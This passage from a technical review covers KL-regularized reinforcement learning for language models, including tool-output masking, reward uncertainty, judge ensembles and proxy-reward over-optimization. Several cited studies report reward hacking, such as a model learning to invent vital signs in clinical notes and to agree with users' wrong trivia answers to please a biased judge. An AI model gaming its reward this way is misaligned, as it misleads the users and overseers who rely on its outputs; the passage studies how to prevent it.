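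Without the mask, the loss treats a search result as if the model had chosen it. It raises or lowers the probability of text that the model will never write, according to how well the whole attempt went. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes when there is no mask and the environment returns unexpected text. *ReToolSQL*, whose agent inspects databases, adds that training without a mask would reward the model for memorizing the rows that its queries return. It therefore leaves those tokens out of the importance ratio as well as the loss. The importance ratio corrects for differences between the current model and the one that generated the data.

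Masking has become routine. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents out of a loss that includes the KL term. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises building the mask as text arrives and checking it in code before training. With a correct mask, ordinary policy-gradient training already includes Levine's repair. A lucky search result can still raise the score of a poor query in a single run, but over many runs the average gradient reflects the query's average result.

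*SSRL* (2025) tested a case in which this argument doesn't apply. Its model generates the "search results" itself, from its own parameters, so the exact gradient should include those tokens. Masking them still improved performance, perhaps by making updates less noisy or by protecting the model's existing knowledge.

A model can learn to predict the environment in a separate training stage, even if reinforcement learning masks the environment's output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, training them to predict the terminal's output as well as the agent's actions. They then ran standard GRPO without this prediction loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks in one attempt, against 5.6% for a model that had learned to predict only the agent's actions. The 8-billion-parameter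 model did slightly worse than its counterpart with one attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). The error estimates cover random variation between repeated attempts on the same tasks, but not differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

Training a model to predict replies is harmless to the objective if the prediction loss is independent of the reward. A model trained on all its runs learns how the terminal behaves. If it were trained only on successful runs, its predictions would move toward those of the trajectory tilt, in which the server accepts nearly every request.

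Tool output can be deterministic even when the model can't predict it. *Search-R1* uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so the same query should return the same passages. A compiler or an unchanging database is also deterministic. In such cases, the model's tokens determine the whole history, the two rules agree, and β log Z is the right value for a policy that can learn the best query for each prompt. The mask is still necessary because the model doesn't write the passages. On new prompts, however, a network may be unable to tell which query will work, and it then has to treat the fixed but unknown reply much like a random one.

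Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models in both random and deterministic environments. They maximized the average reward over complete histories, which is a risk-neutral objective. PPO was more stable than GRPO on a one-step gambling task and on Sokoban, a deterministic puzzle. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where moves have random results. They suggest that randomness makes it hard for PPO's value network to estimate how good each position is.

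Wang and colleagues also found that training ran longer before collapsing when they kept only the starting positions with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top half avoided collapse. In a random environment, rewards again vary because of luck as well as skill. A position where chance alone decides the result would have highly varied rewards and pass the filter, although the model could learn nothing from it.

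### Agentic Monte Carlo

Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid interface that doesn't let customers change the weights. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce the effect of KL-regularized training on such models by sampling. They use "policy" to mean everything that produces the next state, including the environment's transitions. Their target is the trajectory tilt, the reference distribution over whole histories multiplied by exp(r/β).

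The method runs 15 histories in parallel. At one or two chosen steps, a smaller language model estimates the future reward of each partial history. The method then draws 15 copies at random from these histories, favouring those with higher estimates, and continues from there. At the end it keeps the history with the highest reward. The table compares this with a single run and with the best of 15 independent runs, in a simulated online shop (WebShop), a set of school science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). All the agents use the same prompting style.

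| Environment and model | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
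| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The method beats the best of 15 attempts in eight of the nine comparisons, but in most of them the larger gain comes from making 15 attempts instead of one. On SciWorld, using a 3-billion-parameter model without GRPO training, the method needed 25 parallel histories to overtake a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with GRPO. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, five histories were enough to overtake a GRPO-trained model with 7 billion parameters.

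The one loss shows a risk of resampling, which copies some histories and drops others midway. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail rewards and a perfect value estimate, resampling raises the group's average reward, but they note that it can lower the maximum. Suppose one of two histories is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. At β = 1, the value they use, each new copy comes from the failing history with probability 27%, so there is a 7% chance that both copies fail, whereas keeping both originals would have guaranteed a success.

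The practical algorithm only loosely samples from the trajectory tilt. The exact weights require the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), but the derivation replaces this with the future reward observed in a single history, and training with a squared-error loss then estimates a mean. On the tree with the random server, weights from a true mean would favour A, as the penalized optimum does. The training data has the opposite bias because Hwang and colleagues keep only the best of three histories for each training task, or the best of eight in TextCraft. If luck alone gives a 1% success rate, the selected histories would have success rates of about 3% and 8%.

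They describe GRPO as aiming at the same optimal distribution as their method, which is true in a deterministic environment. When replies are random, GRPO can still change only the model's tokens, so the best it can reach is the penalized optimum. A sampler that discards histories with unlucky replies can get closer to the tilt.

### When luck is fair to select

Under the trajectory tilt, B leads to a win 99.6% of the time. This is false as a forecast, but it can be true of histories selected afterwards. Suppose a developer runs the reference policy in the random-server tree and filters complete histories by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, the filter keeps about one run in 119. The kept histories have an average reward of 0.797, and those that took B won 99.6% of the time, because the filter discarded most of the unlucky runs.

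A gamble with a rare large prize becomes more attractive if only the best of several runs counts. The table gives the expected reward of the best run when every run follows the same policy.

| Number of runs | Penalized optimum (picks B 0.7% of the time) | Trajectory tilt's policy (picks B 59.9% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| 15 | 0.501 | 0.543 |
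| 100 | 0.504 | 0.726 |

With seven or more runs, the optimistic policy is better, but it is still not the best plan for that purpose. With 15 runs, for example, sending one to A and fourteen to B would earn 0.566. The right amount of risk depends on the number of runs, which the formula for the tilt does not include.

Selecting lucky runs in this way is legitimate only if the discarded runs have no consequences, as in a simulated shop or a sandboxed program. An agent that places real orders in 15 parallel runs and keeps the best run has still placed the orders from the other 14. The random outcomes must also be independent across runs. If one event, such as a server failure, decides the outcome of all 15, picking B in every run still wins only 1% of the time. Resampling midway also requires copying the environment's state at that point along with the partial history.

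Hwang and colleagues give live chat as an example where only one history can be used. A developer can generate 15 candidate replies and send the one with the highest estimated value. But the customer will answer only the reply that is sent, so the estimate has to average over the customer's possible answers. Ranking the candidates by the tilt's value would favour a reply that delights one customer in a hundred and annoys the rest.

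The same limit applies to the paper's suggestion that future work distil the method into a smaller network that needs no parallel runs. If the network learns by imitating the selected histories, it will copy the risky choices without the selection that made them rewarding. In the tree with the random server, exact samples from the tilt have an average reward of 0.797, but a network that imitated them perfectly would average 0.207 in single live runs.

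## When the reward of a given response is itself uncertain

A server's random reply changes which history is scored, but the score can be random even for a fixed history. An AI judge may give the same answer 0.7 on one call and 0.4 on the next, two raters may disagree about it, and a reward model may have seen too few similar answers to score it reliably. The result that risk attitude drops out also assumed that the finished response fixes the reward, and these cases violate that assumption.

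### Noise and missing knowledge

Some of this randomness averages out. If a judge's score for one response varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of nine independent calls has a standard deviation of 0.1. Statisticians call such noise aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. For example, a reward model run twice on the same response normally returns the same score, even if that score is wrong.

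Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, attribute epistemic uncertainty to how rarely raters compare some items. They model each item's chance of winning a comparison with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. Suppose one response won both of its comparisons and another won 70 out of 100. With a uniform prior, the estimated win rates are 0.75 ± 0.19 for the first and 0.70 ± 0.05 for the second, so a rule that ignores the uncertainty prefers the first.

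Disagreement between raters can be of either kind. *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) attributes random preference labels to people's diverse backgrounds. If a developer wants to please the average user, this disagreement is noise, and asking more raters would reveal the average. If the developer wants to please one particular user whose taste is unknown, asking more of the other raters won't settle what that user prefers.

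### Averaging scores or exponentiating them

Let μ(y) be the mean of the random score of response y. The KL-penalized objective averages over both the sampled response and its score, so μ(y) replaces the reward in the objective and in the exponential tilt. The spread of a response's scores around μ(y) has no effect on the optimal policy.

Exponentiating individual scores leads to a different policy. Suppose a developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores each with one call to the judge, and keeps it with probability proportional to exp(r/β). On average, the probability of keeping y is proportional to E_p[exp(r/β)], as if y's reward were β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This is the same optimistic rule as for random replies, with the judge's score as the environment's last move, and it favors responses with uncertain scores.

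The numbers in Tolpin's one-step example also describe a pass/fail judge that approves a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. Filtering on single verdicts therefore multiplies the odds of the good answer by at most nine, far less than the KL-penalized optimum does at β = 0.1. Averaging several verdicts on each answer before exponentiating brings the multiplier closer to the optimum's.

Ordinary policy-gradient training uses each response's mean reward, because independent noise in the scores cancels over many updates. GRPO does this only approximately, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Epistemic errors don't cancel under either method. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise answer and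 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The group's mean is 9, so the concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. The paper proposes training a reward model to predict a range of scores and giving responses with wide ranges less weight in training.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic reward

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two formulas that replace an uncertain reward with a single number. The formulas differ only in sign.

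The optimistic formula uses Levine's yes-or-no variable, which here marks a response as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β). Since r is unknown, that probability becomes the average E_p[exp(r/β)], and Bayes' rule gives the usual tilt with an effective reward of

r_opt(y) = β log E_p[exp(r/β)].

The pessimistic formula applies the worst-case problem behind the risk-averse certainty equivalent to the score of a single response. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q, and pays β per nat of KL divergence from p:

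r_rob(y) = min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If the score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the series for these certainty equivalents stops after the variance term, so the two effective rewards are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose that the reference policy is equally likely to give a steady response, scored 0.5 ± 0.05, or an uncertain one, scored 0.4 ± 0.3. At β = 0.1:

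| Rule | Effective reward, steady | Effective reward, uncertain | Probability of steady | Mean reward | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.40 | 73% | 0.473 | 0.462 |
| Pessimistic | 0.49 | −0.05 | 99.5% | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Optimistic | 0.51 | 0.85 | 3% | 0.403 | 0.349 |

The last two columns use the mean scores. There, the pessimistic and optimistic policies both have lower values than the untrained reference's 0.450. The pessimistic policy earns the most reward but moves too far from the reference to get it, so caution about rewards doesn't necessarily keep a model close to its starting point.

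*A Unifying Lens* calls the optimistic formula the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward when robustness is not a concern, but this is true only under its particular definition of "optimal". Conditioning on a good result raises the estimate of the score as well as the probability of the response, which is the mistake Levine identified for random dynamics. If we apply Levine's solution, which is to hold p fixed and optimize only the policy, the formula uses the mean reward again.

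A risk-neutral developer therefore needs a separate reason for pessimism, and selecting responses by their estimated scores provides one. If 32 equally good responses have estimated scores with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 0.62 on average. A Bayesian estimate with an accurate prior would correct for this, but a reward model's raw score doesn't. Subtracting more from scores that may have larger errors is a rough substitute for that correction.

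### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

The usual way to get a distribution of scores is to train several reward models and treat their K scores, R₁ to R_K, as equally likely. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *A Unifying Lens* recovers all three from the pessimistic formula, which for an ensemble is

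r_rob = −β log[(1/K) Σ exp(−R_i/β)].

The risk-averse certainty equivalent of a response's score approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum score as β shrinks to zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspect response at 0.8 and the other two score it at 0.1. The mean is 0.66 and the variance is 0.0784.

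| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.268 |
| 0.05 | 0.180 | −0.124 |
| 0.01 | 0.116 | −3.26 |

At β = 0.05, the variance penalty gives a value below the lowest of the ensemble's ten scores, which no weighted average of them could produce. *A Unifying Lens* points out this flaw but still recommends the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because they give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. The recommendation looks wrong at the small values of β in current use. With K members, the full formula gives a value between the lowest score and β log K above it. With five members and β = 0.001, that is within 0.002 of the lowest score, so a developer might as well use the lowest score.

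Reward model i on its own would multiply the probability of a response by exp(R_i/β). The optimistic rule multiplies it by the arithmetic mean of these factors, the mean rule by their geometric mean, and the pessimistic rule by their harmonic mean. One very high R_i can dominate the arithmetic mean, and one very low R_i can dominate the harmonic mean.

### Should β also set the caution?

In these formulas, β is the penalty coefficient both for moving the policy away from the reference and for the adversary's changes to the score distribution. Using one coefficient leaves one fewer setting to tune, and the units match because both penalties are measured in reward per nat. It also makes some sense to be more cautious about the reward when the policy may move further.

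But how far a model should move from the reference policy depends partly on what that policy captures that the reward leaves out, while how much to deduct for an uncertain score depends on the quality of the reward model. Using the same β for both has large effects when β is small. For the uncertain response, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the deduction from 0.45 to 4.5. Each unit of deduction also counts ten times as much in the policy's log-odds, so the total effect on the log-odds grows a hundredfold.

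Past practice doesn't support tying the two coefficients together either. Coste and colleagues used variance weights such as 0.1 and 0.5, and their best training runs mostly had β = 0.01, for which the formula gives a weight of 50. *A Unifying Lens* suggests that a freely chosen weight may have been compensating for badly calibrated variances. It also accepts that the two coefficients "need not coincide" and proposes cβ for the adversary, where a larger c means less pessimism. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the effective rewards in the example are 0.499 and 0.355, and the policy picks the steady response 81% of the time instead of 99.5%. Separate coefficients seem the better default, just as an agent's attitude to random replies needs its own coefficient, β_env.

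### What the spread has to measure

The deduction is proportional to the variance, so doubling σ quadruples the deduction. If the uncertain response's true standard deviation is 0.15 but the reward model's estimate is 0.3, the deduction is 0.45 when it should be 0.11. The pessimistic rule works only if σ for each response is about the size of the errors the reward model actually makes.

Standard training data can discard information about confidence, because a response that 51% of raters prefer and one that 99% prefer can both be labeled "preferred". *A Unifying Lens* recommends training on graded labels with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score.

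Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores, so two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one gives scores 3 points higher. The minimum would then come from the lower-scoring model for every response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the implied rewards of several DPO models. It subtracts each model's average over other responses to the same prompt, then takes the minimum across models.

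*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate reward uncertainty, including ensembles and a Bayesian final layer, on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the underlying language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. For the two models examined in detail, average calibration error for predicted preferences was below 0.1. These tests used a fixed set of responses and no reinforcement learning.

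Pan and colleagues prove that their ranges contain the true reward at a chosen rate if new responses are exchangeable with the calibration examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Optimization soon breaks this condition by moving the policy toward high-scoring responses, which weakens the guarantee for the responses where the developer most needs it.

### What ensembles have achieved

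In a recent test, the choice of rule for combining reward models made little difference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems and used five reward models to pick one answer per problem. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty each led to a right answer on 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the best single reward model. The differences from the mean are within the margin of error. Compared with the average result for a single model, using all five raised the share of right picks by 2.8 percentage points. It also reduced the overstatement of quality, and that effect was clearer. The test is small, and only 41% of the problems had a right answer among the 32.

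*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a much larger effect from discounting rewards for both ensemble disagreement and annotator variability, with up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards eventually led to worse responses, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods needed a β of only 0.01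 to prevent this decline. A single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found that taking the mean of the ensemble members' rewards usually performed best or close to it, while taking the minimum generally did worse. The differing results can be reconciled because cautious rules help when the members make large, separate errors, as small models trained on many wrong labels probably do. Eisenstein and colleagues also found a slight advantage for caution on one task with their smaller reward models.

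How the ensemble members differed mattered more than the rule for combining their rewards. When a single reward model picked from 64 summaries, its choice beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and to 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

### Reward models and judges share errors

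Even separately pretrained reward models had the same weaknesses. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the share of assistant answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. The ensemble didn't prevent either change, because all its members gave higher scores to lists or to longer summaries.

Current AI judges share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By a standard formula for correlated samples, three such judges carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judgments from five small open-weight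 models, each with two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgments. A panel equivalent to more independent judges isn't necessarily more accurate, though. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, although some of these may be sentences that people find ambiguous. A penalty for disagreement between judges would be zero on all of those items.

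Correlation between the judges' errors therefore shrinks the pessimistic rule's deduction while making the ensemble's average less reliable. Afrin and Shihab give formulas for both effects. For example, suppose five judges have individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.13, and the expected variance between judges gives a deduction of 0.36 at β = 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average's typical error rises to 0.24, but the deduction falls to 0.16.

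More sophisticated ways of combining the same scores can't solve this on their own. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for a response that really is that much better. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a unit test or a human assessment, or an assumption about how the judges err.

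## Errors in the upper tail of a proxy reward

A proxy reward, such as a judge's score, can be wrong even if a response gets the same score on every call. The finished response then determines the reward, so if the model also chooses every token, the formulas for π* and V* hold exactly. But they describe the best policy for the judge's scores, and that policy's value to users depends heavily on a few high-scoring responses that the reference model rarely produces. Developers are least likely to have checked those responses.

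### A few responses carry most of the weight

The partition function Z averages exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so high-scoring responses contribute to it far out of proportion to their probability. Suppose scores are normally distributed under the reference policy and β is a third of their standard deviation. The tilted policy's mean score is then three standard deviations above the reference's mean, and half of Z comes from the top 0.13% of reference responses. A developer who checks the judge on 500 reference responses has about an even chance of seeing none of them.

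Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work out a stylized case. Good responses have a true value of 0, and the judge scores them correctly. Bad responses have a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score γ. If the reference policy produces a bad response with probability ε, the tilted policy produces one with probability

ε exp(γ/β) / [1 − ε + ε exp(γ/β)].

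With ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives a bad response with probability 22.03/(0.999 + 22.03) ≈ 0.957, compared with 0.001 under the reference model.

| β | Share of bad responses | V* according to the judge | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.028 | −0.129 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.314 | −0.957 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 0.655 | −1.000 |

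This judge would score well on an ordinary validation test. It is right on 99.9% of the reference model's responses, and its mean squared error is 0.004. Even a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none that the judge gets wrong.

The arithmetic is the same as in the pass/fail example, but here the responses that gain probability are overrated. Underrating does almost no harm, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. If the judge underrated 0.1% of good responses by 1, V* would fall by only 0.0001.

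Good responses with high scores offer some protection against errors in the upper tail, but a modest scoring error can let wrong responses outweigh a much larger number of good ones. Suppose that 1% of the reference's responses are right and score 1, while another 0.1% are wrong but also score 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is wrong about 9% of the time, because the tilt preserves the ten-to-one ratio of right to wrong responses. If the wrong responses score 1.2, their share rises to 42%, and at 1.5 it reaches 94%.

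At very small β, the formula exaggerates the danger from the rarest responses. With β = 0.001, a score advantage of 1 outweighs odds of one in 10⁴³⁴, but training can reinforce only the responses it samples. A response too rare to be sampled at first may still become common enough to be sampled later, as the policy moves toward similar ones.

### Labelling the responses that training would favour

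Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses a developer should send to human experts before training. The experts' labels help correct the judge, and the developer trains the reference model against the corrected scores. Labelling ordinary reference responses is a poor use of the budget in the stylized case, since 999 in 1,000 labels would go to responses the judge already scores correctly.

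Their analysis bounds the regret of the final policy, measured by the penalized objective with true rewards:

regret ≤ (C/2β) × variance of the judge's remaining error.

The variance is over the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a tilted policy to its probability of selection for labelling. The maximum is over policies tilted toward the corrected score, the true reward and every mixture of the two. In the stylized case, sampling from the reference gives C ≈ 957 if the labels don't correct the judge's error, because the tilt makes bad responses about 957 times as likely as under the reference.

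Envelope sampling chooses responses to keep C small without knowing the true reward. Each score function that differs from the judge's by a limited amount has its own tilted policy. For each response, the method takes the highest probability under any of these policies, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case C.

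The result has a simple form. If p is a response's probability under the policy optimized against the current judge, the method multiplies p by

1 / [p + (1 − p) exp(−s/β)],

where s is the largest error allowed for that response. It then rescales. A developer can therefore sample from the judge-optimized model and keep its rarer responses more often. This requires optimizing against the flawed judge once in order to find out what it overrates. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward and the corrected score both lie within the chosen distance of the judge, which a developer usually can't verify.

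Envelope sampling can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/ε. Suppose there are K different bad responses and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. Sampling from the reference then takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels to correct them all, while envelope sampling takes on the order of K log K. No method of choosing responses can improve on the order of K log K.

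One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored notes for completeness, and its rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert reviewer. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes from either the reference model or the envelope. The table gives averages over three seeds after 128 training updates.

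| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling reference notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A sample of eight reference notes has only about a 12% chance of including at least one with three or more invented vital signs, so the ordinary method's failure is unsurprising. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but improved quality over the untrained model by only 0.007. A language model rated the notes, and physicians might judge them differently.

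The second experiment follows the stylized case more closely. A user states a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model can give either the correct answer or the user's. The judge was prompted to reward agreement with the user. Because there were only two possible answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the tilt exactly. At β = 0.25, optimizing against the judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on reference answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while the same number of labels on envelope answers reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting labels for all 116 question-answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference. Because the judge was deliberately biased, the experiment tests the method's arithmetic more than how often such errors occur.

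### When the penalty costs almost nothing

In the stylized case the judge's score has a maximum, but without one the KL penalty can fail completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(ax) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive a. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every β and no optimal policy exists.

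Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy reward X is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a fixed c. Responses above the threshold score at least t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is about (c/t) log[(c/t)/P(X > t)], where P is the probability under the reference policy. Because the tail is heavy, log[1/P(X > t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

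For example, suppose that P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and c = 10.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference | Probability of exceeding it, new policy | Increase in mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

If the new probability is 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the mean grows without limit as t increases, while the divergence still goes to zero. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.0003 nats would raise the mean by at most about 0.02.

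The last policy in the table differs noticeably from the reference on one response in 100,000. If true quality is light-tailed, average true quality therefore hardly changes, and users gain almost nothing from the higher proxy score.

The theorem also holds for a language model that chooses every token, if the score depends only on the finished text and has a finite mean under the reference policy. The judge's errors need not be independent of true quality. However, the theorem proves only that such policies exist, so training could reach a different high-scoring policy with a larger divergence and better responses.

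A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many responses, so the score has a maximum and its tail cannot be literally heavy. Z is therefore finite and the tilt exists. Kwa and colleagues argue that a score can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

Bounded scores give a stronger guarantee. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy can raise the mean by more than √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.012. A bound therefore prevents large gains when the divergence is tiny. It doesn't prevent the failure in the stylized case, where the optimal policy diverges from the reference by 6.4 nats and the gain in score still exceeds the penalty of 0.64. Clipping scores can also create new errors. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous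 one.

### Light tails are not enough

Suppose the score is V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. The tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and because these factors are independent, V has the same distribution as it would if the judge made no errors. Selecting for X adds KL divergence without improving quality, but lowering β still improves quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit. Their condition needs to be slightly stricter, because an exponential tail counts as light under their definition but makes Z infinite once β is small enough.

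Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the stylized case, the judge overrates exactly the responses that are bad. Even a score that is correct on average at every level of quality can mislead. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality V has a standard normal distribution. The error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. At β = 0.5, tilting by true quality gives an average V of 2, but tilting by the noisy score gives only 0.49, because the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Under extreme selection for high scores, average V tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because selection still favours the best responses within the noisy range. They are still right that quality stops improving.

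Two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have been tested for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, while one test on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text failed to find a way to raise the mean score much with little KL divergence. Giving the best text it found 1% of the time would raise the mean score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

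These results make errors that depend on true quality a more likely explanation than heavy tails for the over-optimization seen in practice. Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimizing a reward model eventually lowers true quality. This appears to conflict with the light-tailed result of Kwa and colleagues, who attribute the difference to such dependent errors.

A different penalty can limit the damage if the tail is heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) caps the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 instead of the KL divergence. The best policy then multiplies the reference probabilities by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) for scores r above a cutoff t, and by zero below it. This factor grows as a power of the score, much more slowly than an exponential, so the mean score stays finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

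Capping the Rényi divergence also reduces the harm in the stylized case but doesn't remove it. A cap of 0.1 nats on the KL divergence allows 3.8% bad responses, and the same cap on the Rényi divergence of order 2 allows 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that higher orders kept the proxy closer to true reward in training runs, both with artificially heavy-tailed scores and with token sequences chosen to exploit a reward model. They had to create the heavy tails because open reward models tend to look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

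### A reference that only imitates people

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe and that errors come from the proxy reward. But the reference policy is usually a predictive model that imitates human text, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such a model is different from staying close to the people it imitates.

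KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between two distributions can be infinite even when both are close to a third. Suppose that people never take a certain action, and a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.001. The divergence from the people's behaviour to the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people's behaviour, because it sometimes takes that action.

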